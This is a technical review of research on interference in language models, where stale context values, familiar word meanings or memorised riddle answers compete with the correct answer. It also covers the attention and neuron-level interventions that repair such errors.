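With 46 categories, the researchers raised the number of values per category from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling, though it fell more slowly for larger models. When there were few values per category, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. As the number grew, wrong answers came from earlier in the prompt, and at the highest numbers models increasingly gave values that were not in the prompt.

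More updates also make the prompt longer. To keep the length constant, Wang and Sun gave all 46 categories 125 or 350 values each and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time with two categories, but less than 5 per cent of the time with all 46. Length alone therefore can't explain the errors. But the result is also hard to explain by interference from outdated values alone, because each of the two categories had over a hundred of them and they caused almost no errors. The number of answers a model has to keep apart also seems to matter.

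Telling models to forget all earlier updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the remaining errors clustered on values given just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up question and reply about the current values, then putting the remaining updates in a new message, worked better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per category as it had with 30 to 45 without the exchange.

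### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave similar streams to 39 models and asked for either the last value of each category, which tests proactive interference, or the first, which tests the reverse, retroactive interference.

All 39 models did better on first values than on last values. Average accuracy on first values was 96 per cent with 50 values per category and 25 per cent with 300. On last values, it fell from 94 per cent with three values to 3 per cent with 300. Chattaraj and Raj describe this as the reverse of the usual human pattern. The comparison is loose, though, since people in memory experiments no longer have the earlier list in front of them.

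Model size explained 49 per cent of the variation in scores for first values but only 6 per cent for last values, a weaker relationship than Wang and Sun had found. The scores of individual models need some caution, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same published score for first values even though, with 300 values, GPT-5 got 38 per cent right and o1 got 100 per cent.

The researchers also sorted about 15,000 errors, including some from 15 further models with incomplete results. These are the percentages of each kind:

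| | Asked for the first value | Asked for the last value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0 | 56.1 |
| A value from a different category | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A value that was not in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8 | 0.7 |

About 97 per cent of the wrong last values that models gave were outdated values from the right category. The missing answers are harder to interpret. Competition can make a person leave a blank, but a model that has to list 46 answers may simply skip some.

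Fabrication was below 1 per cent in both conditions, whereas Wang and Sun saw it grow at high loads. Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories, which may have removed some of the worst breakdowns. The models showed no sign of uncertainty in more than 97 per cent of their errors. They explicitly declined to answer in 8.6 per cent of the cases where they gave no last value, and in none where they gave no first value.

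### Overwriting at a fixed length

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, use the term stale binding for an answer that gives an old value of the right variable. In their simplest test, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of lines that assigned a number to a variable and then overwrote it several times. Unrelated lines kept the length fixed. The model got these percentages right:

| | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
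|---|---|---|---|
| Two old values | 91 | 85 | 70 |
| Eight old values | 51 | 45 | 38 |

Equally long prompts without overwrites remained easy. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable in question, and the other two were numbers from elsewhere in the prompt.

Qwen favoured later assignments, though not strongly enough to always produce the last one. The most recent old value made up 100 per cent of its errors when there were two old values and 44 per cent when there were eight. If Qwen had chosen among the assignments at random, those shares would have been 50 and 12.5 per cent.

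In a harder test, each prompt gave 256 old identifiers for an item such as a delivery route before giving the current one. When asked for a direct answer, Qwen2.5-7B got none of 36 prompts right and GPT-4o got three. When the same number of earlier updates applied to a different record, both models got all 36 right. This control comes close to the counterfactual that defines interference, because the models answer correctly when the earlier values are no longer candidates. But it also removes the need to work out which update came last, so it doesn't explain why the models gave old values.

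GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, solved all 36 prompts that contained 256 old values. Plain overwriting of a single item no longer seems to be much of a problem for the strongest models.

Compressing a model can make the problem worse. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) stored the weights of three small models at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. When the values were words, old values rose from 21.5 to 24.6 per cent of all answers. They suggest that compression blurs the differences between similar words. Their better evidence for this is that when the values were numbers, the loss from compression did not grow with the number of updates. The rise in old values is not separate evidence, because 2,007 of the 2,009 errors before compression were already old values, so almost any extra error would have been one too.

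### Reading the current value from a wrong answer

To find out whether the model still represents the current preference internally, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 471 of them and an old one in 589. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's final-layer state at the position where it produces the answer.

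On old-value errors, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3 to 6 per cent. In the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues, the probes lost accuracy at the position where the model had to answer, but here the information had reached that position. A successful probe still doesn't show that the model used the information.

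Many of these errors are also open to dispute. In half the dialogues, the user later says something like "I am still thinking about" the old preference while comparing options, which could mean they have gone back to it. Those dialogues produced 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers. When Guo and colleagues changed the remark so that the user called the old choice no longer current, Qwen's rate of old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 85 to 26 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell from 19 per cent to zero.

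Some interference remained even when the user explicitly called the old value outdated. When the researchers moved that remark from far before the question to just before it, and changed nothing else the user said, the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o never gave the old value, wherever the remark was placed.

### How old values can outweigh the current one

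An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing its key vector with the query vector at the current position. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small group of heads in Gemma and Llama models that uses an updated link between an item and its attribute to retrieve the attribute.

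Guo and colleagues propose that stale binding happens when attention favours old values over the current one, which they call attention drift. They measure it as

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

where $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total attention on old and current values. After adjusting for prompt length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen's failures than in its correct answers. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Conflicting updates did shift attention towards old values in all five models with reliable controls, but the shift also occurred when the answer was right.

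A model with one attention layer shows how the number of old values could matter. Suppose the chance of answering with a value equals the attention on it. The current value has score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, so

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

If all the old values have the same score and the current value leads each of them by $\Delta$, dividing the top and bottom by $e^{s_c}$ gives

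$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a lead of $\Delta = 1$, the current value is 2.7 times as likely as any single old value. Its probability falls from 0.73 with one old value to 0.58 with two, 0.25 with eight and 0.04 with 64, even though its score doesn't change. To keep the probability at 0.5, the lead would have to grow as $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of old values. The log odds of the current value are $\Delta - \ln k$, so they fall linearly with $\ln k$, much as accuracy does in Wang and Sun's streams.

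This explanation has a gap. The old values are different answers, so their scores don't add together. The current value scores higher than each of them, so a model that always gives its top-scoring answer would still choose it, and Guo and colleagues ran their main tests with that kind of model. The formula makes more sense if scores vary from prompt to prompt, since having more old values makes it more likely that at least one will outscore the current value. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, the formula above gives the exact chance that the current value scores highest.

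The most recent value isn't guaranteed to get the most attention either. Many models represent distance by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes the score a sum of cosine waves in the distance $d$. With a single wave, $\cos(2\pi d/10)$, a current value 1 token back scores 0.81 and an old value 5 tokens back scores −1, so the current value gets about 6 times as much attention. Adding five tokens to the end of the prompt changes the distances to 6 and 10 and the scores to −0.81 and 1, so the old value now gets about 6 times as much. Real attention heads combine many waves and also respond to content, so they can learn to prefer recent values, but this way of encoding distance doesn't guarantee that they will.

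### Changing where the model attends

Interventions give better evidence that attention causes the errors. Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and renamed the variable in the earlier lines, which led the model to answer correctly. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention keys of the old assignments restored 49 per cent of the gap between the current and old values' scores. Copying the key of the current assignment moved the score further towards the old value, so the failure seems to come mainly from how closely the old assignments match the question.

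Pythia-160M has only 144 attention heads, so the researchers could search all of them for those that most favoured old values. Removing these heads corrected 38.4 per cent of the old-value errors on separate examples. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent on average, though some sets corrected as many as 30 per cent.

One influential head gave the current value 75 per cent of its attention across the competing assignments when the model answered correctly, and 40 per cent when the model answered with an old value. In those errors, the strongest old value received only about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one. The information the head would copy from the current assignment hardly differed between correct answers and these errors.

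The researchers also tried to repair the errors by adding a bias to attention scores in selected heads while the model was answering:

$$s'_{\text{current}} = s_{\text{current}} + \beta, \qquad s'_{\text{old}} = s_{\text{old}} - \beta$$

In five models they adjusted $\beta$ to each prompt, and for comparison they put a reminder of the current value before the question:

| | Accuracy before (%) | With attention repair (%) | With a reminder (%) | Old-value errors corrected |
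|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |

At least 98 per cent of the answers that were already correct stayed correct, and applying the same treatment at random positions had almost no effect. A fixed bias worked less well, correcting only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

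The repair shows that attention can control the answer but is an imperfect test of interference. A separate program first has to find the current value, and the bias then strengthens that value as well as weakening its competitors. Strengthening the correct value could fix an error even if there was no strong competitor. Copying the old assignments' keys tests interference more directly because it changes only the competitors.

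A network can also learn by itself to discount outdated entries. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) adds a component that scores how much each stored entry still matters and lowers the attention on those that score low. With this component, a network of only 793,000 parameters answered 97 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten competing updates. Versions without it stayed below 18 per cent regardless of the number of updates, so they may never have learned the task properly.

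### Long logs and the limits of computation

Guo and colleagues also tested more capable models on logs of 2,048 operations, most of which rotated parcels or software files among 16 slots. The models had to say which item was now in a given slot, ignoring operations that were only tests or had been cancelled. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, got 13 wrong and ran out of space on 9. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

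The log in these prompts never states the current answer, so the model has to work it out, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. In one failed case, Claude Opus 4.8 traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then followed it to the wrong slot. Those moves covered about three quarters of the log, which suggests that a full trace takes about 280 moves. If the model had a 99.8 per cent chance of getting each move right, it would get the whole trace right 57 per cent of the time, which is close to the 58 per cent of completed answers that Claude Opus 4.8 got right.

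All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot before. This isn't evidence of interference, because with only 16 items and hundreds of changes to each slot, almost any wrong item would have been there earlier.

Still, the length of the calculation probably doesn't fully explain the errors. In a pilot study, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four logs, but got all four right when the researchers removed or cancelled the operations that didn't affect the answer and kept every necessary step. A larger follow-up ran out of funding, but all 18 answers that came back were right. The model may therefore have trouble finding the next relevant line among many similar ones. Similar lines could be competing at each step, or the model could be overlooking lines.

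Smaller models that answer without writing out their reasoning may not follow the steps in order. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move them. Probes on CodeLlama-13B identified the contents of the box in the question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but could not recover the contents of all the boxes. The model seemed to gather the relevant statements only when it reached the question.

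The models marked the object itself as removed, whichever box it was in. If a prompt said to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left it out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark corrected 66 per cent of these errors in CodeLlama-13B and 59 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. When a prompt removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama-13B still left it out 62 per cent of the time, and erasing the mark corrected only 24 per cent of those errors. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the order of the instructions, which the model still has to work out after the mark is gone.

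## Familiar meanings and familiar answers that override the question

When a word or question in a prompt is very familiar, a model may use the word's usual meaning or give the question's usual answer, even if the prompt calls for a different one. A contract might define a "day" as a working day, and a model might still count weekends. As with updated values, the prompt contains the information for a correct answer, but here the competing association comes from training.

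### Giving a word a new meaning

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures how strongly a word's usual meaning persists after a prompt replaces it. One prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor" according to the glossary alone. The right answer is "forest" and the competing answer is "hospital". In the matched control, a word with no strong link to hospitals, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question.

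For each prompt $x$, with right answer $t$ and competitor $c$, Wang calculated the margin

$$S(x) = \log P(t \mid x) - \log P(c \mid x)$$

and then how much of it the familiar word removed:

$$\Delta = \bar{S}(\text{control}) - S(\text{conflict})$$

The bar shows an average over several control words. When the prompt redefined "class", Gemma-2-2B-Instruct favoured "forest" over "hospital" by a margin of 16.78, or odds of about 19 million to one. When it redefined "doctor", the margin was 8.75 lower, at 8.03, or about 3,000 to one. The average drop over six control words was 8.61.

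Gemma still scored the right answer far above the competitor. Wang counts any loss of margin as interference, but the loss causes an error only if the competitor ends up ahead. The averages don't show how often that happened. The measure is closer to the delay in the human Stroop task, where people usually name the right colour but take longer.

Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four kinds of prompt on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average loss in margin ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the models. Wang also asked each question without a definition, to measure the model's usual preference for the competitor over the new meaning. The last column below gives the extra margin lost for each additional unit of that preference.

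| Kind of redefinition | Example | Competitor | Average loss of margin | Extra loss per unit of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 0.03 |

Except with opposites, a competitor that was 10 units stronger beforehand reduced the right answer's margin by another 1.5 to 2 units. The definition seems to cancel most, but not all, of the word's usual meaning. If associations compete, stronger competitors should interfere more, as they did here, although Wang compared different words and did not strengthen any one competitor.

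With opposites, the strength of the competitor made no reliable difference. The wording of the question may explain this, because those prompts asked for a synonym of the word, while the others asked for a related word. Opposites also produced the one exception to the general pattern, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the familiar word slightly increased the margin.

### When lowering the competitor fails

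Wang then used activation patching on five of the smaller models to find what restores the lost margin. Wang copied internal states from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the question. Copying all three restored between 92 and 106 per cent of the lost margin. Leaving out the state at the new meaning reduced this to between 59 and 89 per cent, even though that word is the same in both prompts. These tests used only opposites, so they may not explain what happens with "doctor".

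In a further test, Wang kept the other two states but took the one at the new meaning from a different item. These are the average changes in Gemma-2-2B:

| State at the new meaning | Right answer's logit | Competitor's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| From a different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

When the repair failed, the competitor's logit fell further than when it worked, but the right answer's logit fell even more. The same thing happened in the other four models. The swap probably erased the word's new meaning, because a different item usually has a different one.

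This matters for any experiment that tries to detect interference by weakening a competitor. If the right answer doesn't appear afterwards, the model may never have learned it, or the intervention may have weakened the right answer too. Wang reports logits for only two words, and part of the drop may be common to every word, in which case that part would not affect the output. A shared drop would also not affect the change in margin between the two words.

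### Answering with the word instead of the colour

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a written version of the Stroop task. Each item had a colour word and a label stating the ink colour, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. When the two conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. In an earlier study, people's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The models answered with the colour word on 37.6 per cent of the conflicting items, which accounted for about five in six of their errors. People did so on 4.2 per cent.

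The ink colour was in the prompt, so the models had the information they needed. Some may have misunderstood the task, though. A model that repeated the word instead of naming the ink colour would get every matching item right and every conflicting item wrong. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the people saw real coloured words and none of them took the written version.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did better than the smaller ones, but Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across all 54 models. Conflict raised the error rate of the nine larger models by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. With so few models, the true difference from people could be anywhere from zero to 14 points.

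Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran a better-controlled experiment with images. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on images in which a colour word conflicted with its ink. CLIP chose the right ink colour for about 20 per cent of them. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonword and kept the font and ink the same, CLIP chose the right colour about 78 per cent of the time. CLIP could evidently identify the ink colour, so this is a fairly clear case of interference from the word's meaning, although CLIP only ranks captions and doesn't write answers.

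### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on this question from 0 to 85 per cent with a structured prompt, but *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a prompt mostly stopped working inside a longer one.

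Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how the answer depends on distance. In seven open-weight models they measured the margin

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

at 14 distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

If the need for the car governed the answer, distance would be irrelevant. The car wash curve would then be flat, and below zero at every distance. If the purpose of the trip were just one consideration among several, the curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but sit lower by a constant amount:

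$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

All seven models had curves of similar shape (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), and none was flat. The shift $\delta$ was between −2.0 and −10.1. In six models, this shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances. Those six favoured walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question, and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

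The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings, but its curve also sloped with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a margin of 0.9. Its shift of −2.5 lowered that to −1.6, so it chose to drive. With a coffee shop margin of 3, the same shift would have left a margin of 0.5, and the model would have said to walk. Li and colleagues point out that the model would seem to have reasoned about the need for the car if it were judged by this question alone.

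The curves fit interference quite well, since the purpose of the trip supports "drive" and the short distance supports "walk" more strongly. But the question mentions a car, so the shift toward "drive" could come from a simple link between "car" and "drive" and may not reflect an understanding that the car has to be there. The switch at longer distances is ambiguous too, because people usually drive that far whatever the reason for the trip. Li and colleagues scored the models' immediate answers, so the curves don't show what the models would do after writing out their reasoning.

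### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that recommends driving by default would get the car wash question right without taking the car into account. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, and someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

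Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the more demanding action (driving, say) when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit. Then

$$\text{selectivity} = p_A - p_R, \qquad \text{paired accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2}$$

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = p_R = 1$. Its accuracy on the original questions is 100 per cent, but its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 50 per cent. The difference between ordinary and paired accuracy is

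$$p_A - \text{paired accuracy} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

Ordinary accuracy therefore flatters a model whenever it applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones. This was true of all ten models in the test. These are the results for six of them and for the people who checked the questions:

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
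| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the original questions but fourth on paired accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered the car wash question correctly, came eighth. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same people's answers to decide which scenarios to keep.

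A cautious default explains many of the right answers, but it can't explain the car wash error, because such a default would push a model towards driving. The error also persisted in CORE-100. When something had to be present at the destination, the models chose the right action 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement. They said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

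These errors depend partly on how strong the misleading detail is. In a separate benchmark, Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in strong, medium and weak versions, for example by varying how attractive the shortcut was. The average accuracy of 14 models was 70 per cent on the strong versions, 76 per cent on the medium and 84 per cent on the weak.

Explicitly stating the requirement also helped some models. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause of similar length did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. This is consistent with the original question being a weak cue for the requirement, but stating the requirement would also strengthen the right answer against a competing one. General instructions to think about steps or preconditions helped much less. Only one of 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of just 0.04.

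### Altered riddles and puzzles

Memorised answers can compete in a similar way. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that a straightforward answer would be correct. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

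Nine models answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A group of 100 people answered 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones correctly. In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. All the models answered without an extended thinking mode, which might have helped.

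The researchers measured how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40 per cent of each one and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The odds of solving the altered version fell by about a quarter for each standard deviation increase in recall. This is good evidence that the memorised riddle competes with the question.

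However, a model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always give the familiar answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, but Claude solved 35 per cent of the altered riddles and Gemini solved 86 per cent. Gemini had some way of suppressing the familiar answer, or of detecting the change, that the other models lacked.

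The human results are less informative than they look. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the remaining answers probably came from people with no memorised solution to interfere. Each person also saw three original and three altered riddles in one sitting and could notice that some were plain questions, whereas the models were given each riddle separately.

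Models make similar errors on puzzles with more steps. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles that models solved almost perfectly in their original form. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. In one familiar riddle, a room of lions is safe because they haven't eaten for three years and must be dead. A variant changed this to three days, and a model still chose the lions, answering that they would be dead or very weak.

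### Odd questions and failed inferences

Some of these answers may come from reasonable readings of strange questions. People seldom ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday unless there is a catch, so a model has some reason to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models failed to check whether the question needed a trick. The models also did much worse on the altered riddles even though the researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense, such as a horse called Sunday leaving town on a Monday.

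A charitable reading is more convincing for some of the puzzles by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. In one variant, three ants on a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the chance that two collide. The official answer is zero, because they all go the same way. In its explanation, one model interpreted the phrase to mean that each ant picks a direction at random, which gives the usual answer of three quarters. It may have been correcting an apparent mistake in the question, which would not be interference.

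The car wash answers are harder to defend this way. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an assistant recommended walking and wrote that the only reason to drive would be a mobility problem. Someone who had understood the question differently would be unlikely to say that.

Poor reasoning could also explain these errors. A model may know that a car wash needs a car but fail to apply this to the question, even if nothing competes with that knowledge. Wu and colleagues studied this with 1,145 requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5 per cent. The researchers had selected requests that provoked failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. None of the studies of riddles or hidden requirements tested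 a model released in autumn 2026, and newer models may do better.

In many responses, the model mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. All four then identified the problem more than 90 per cent of the time. This rules out missing knowledge as the cause in these cases, but the first answers had already shown that by mentioning the problem. Repeating the test on requests where a model never mentioned the problem would be more informative.

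Wu and colleagues also raised the avoidance rate with short instructions, such as telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible. Their benchmark had no matching feasible requests, so it can't show whether the instructions also made models object to requests that made sense. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution, which paired scoring would detect.

CORE-100 gives better evidence that the right answer had some support. Models chose the demanding action 73 per cent of the time when something had to be present at the destination, but less than 30 per cent of the time after an edit removed that requirement. The two versions are nearly identical, so a general link between "car" and "drive" can't easily explain the difference. The models were responding to the requirement, though not reliably.

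To show that the short distance caused the error, researchers would have to remove the distance and leave the rest of the question unchanged. Li and colleagues tried this on the original car wash question by masking the distance, replacing it with neutral words or contradicting it. Each change moved every model towards "drive", but how far depended heavily on the replacement.

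## Errors repaired by removing the competing association

Rewording a question is an imprecise way to weaken a competing association, because the new words bring associations of their own. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead keep the question the same and switch off the parts of the network that carry the association. If interference caused the error, the model should then answer correctly.

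### When removal should repair an error

Whether it does depends on where the two answers get their support. Call the parts that researchers switch off $A$. Each answer's logit is roughly the sum of what $A$ adds and what the rest of the network adds:

$$z_{\text{right}} = r_A + r_{\text{rest}}, \qquad z_{\text{competitor}} = c_A + c_{\text{rest}}$$

The model makes the error when the competitor's sum is larger. Removing $A$ leaves only the second terms, so the model then answers correctly if the rest of the network supports the right answer more than any other, including the competitor ($r_{\text{rest}} > c_{\text{rest}}$). Removal therefore repairs the error only if the competitor was ahead because of $A$.

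In the earlier toy case, the right answer has a logit of 4, the competitor 5 and eighteen bystanders 1 each. Suppose $A$ supplies 4 of the competitor's 5. If $A$ adds nothing to the right answer, removing it raises the right answer's probability to 0.51. If $A$ also supplies 2 of the right answer's 4, the right answer still ranks first after the removal, but with a probability of only 0.13. If $A$ supplies 3, the right answer's logit falls to 1, the same as the bystanders', and the repair fails even though the model held the answer.

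A successful repair is better evidence than a failed one, but removing an association can also correct an error for reasons unrelated to interference. Damage to a network can shift its answers in general, and researchers who try enough removals will find one that happens to help. A repair is convincing evidence of interference only if controls exclude these possibilities.

### Decimals and Bible verses

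The best-known attempt concerns the false claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Some models make this mistake, as do children who read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. In October 2024 the nonprofit research lab Transluce used the mistake to demonstrate a tool for inspecting the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Monitor*). When Llama made the mistake, the tool found groups of active neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both links fit the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

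Meng and colleagues then tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons, and it got 55 per cent right. Silencing 500 neurons linked to Bible verses raised accuracy to 76 per cent, removing nearly half of the errors. Silencing random neurons instead left accuracy between 54 and 57 per cent.

Each comparison had only two possible answers, so a model that knew nothing about decimals would score about 50 per cent once its misleading preference was gone. The model scored 76 per cent, which suggests that the rest of its computation often supported the right answer. The test with random neurons rules out the idea that silencing any 500 neurons helps, but it is a fairly weak control because most neurons probably do little when the model reads a pair of decimals. A stricter control would silence neurons that respond just as strongly to the numbers but have nothing to do with verses.

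A new bias could also look like a repair. If silencing the neurons made Llama pick the decimal with fewer digits, the model would get 9.8 and 9.11 right but start getting 9.8 and 9.85 wrong. Total accuracy would still rise if the test contained more pairs of the first kind, so the two kinds need separate scores.

Llama made no mistakes when both decimals had one digit after the point, so it could evidently interpret the question and put numbers in order. This doesn't show that it could use place value, because comparing 9.3 and 9.8 as Bible verses, or comparing only the whole numbers 3 and 8, also gives the right answer.

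Meng and colleagues note that silencing the neurons might have reduced noise in general rather than removed a specific competitor. They add that the neurons might have functions besides representing verses, and that the choice of neurons might fit these comparisons too closely.

A survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the error to the way models split numbers into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares the last tokens. This explanation competes with the Bible-verse one but may still be consistent with interference, because "11 is more than 9" is itself a strong association that place value should override. Both explanations could involve the same neurons if the neurons that respond to verse numbers also help to compare whole numbers.

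### The same question in another format

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly chose 9.11 as larger than 9.8 when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the reply with "A:". It correctly chose 9.8 when the same question was followed by "Answer:". The numbers split into the same tokens in both prompts, so tokenization alone can't explain the error.

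Sandoval ran the model on the successful prompt, saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10 of 32, and pasted it into the failing run. The model then gave the right answer. Pasting the failing run's output into the successful run produced the error. Repeating the repair with layer 9 or 11 did not fix the error. When Sandoval pasted in the state of an entire layer, the model produced gibberish.

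The paper reports success in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials. But the model ran at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks its top-scoring token, so the trials repeated one calculation a thousand times. They show that the result is stable and nothing about other numbers. For that, the five pairs of decimals that Sandoval tried are more useful:

| Pair | With "Answer:" | With "Q:" and "A:" | Repair |
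|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Worked |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |

Two of the five pairs showed the fault, and the repair worked for one of them. An appendix lists four of the five as successes, apparently by including the three that needed no repair. In all five pairs, the larger decimal has fewer digits, so a model that always chose the shorter one would have answered every pair correctly.

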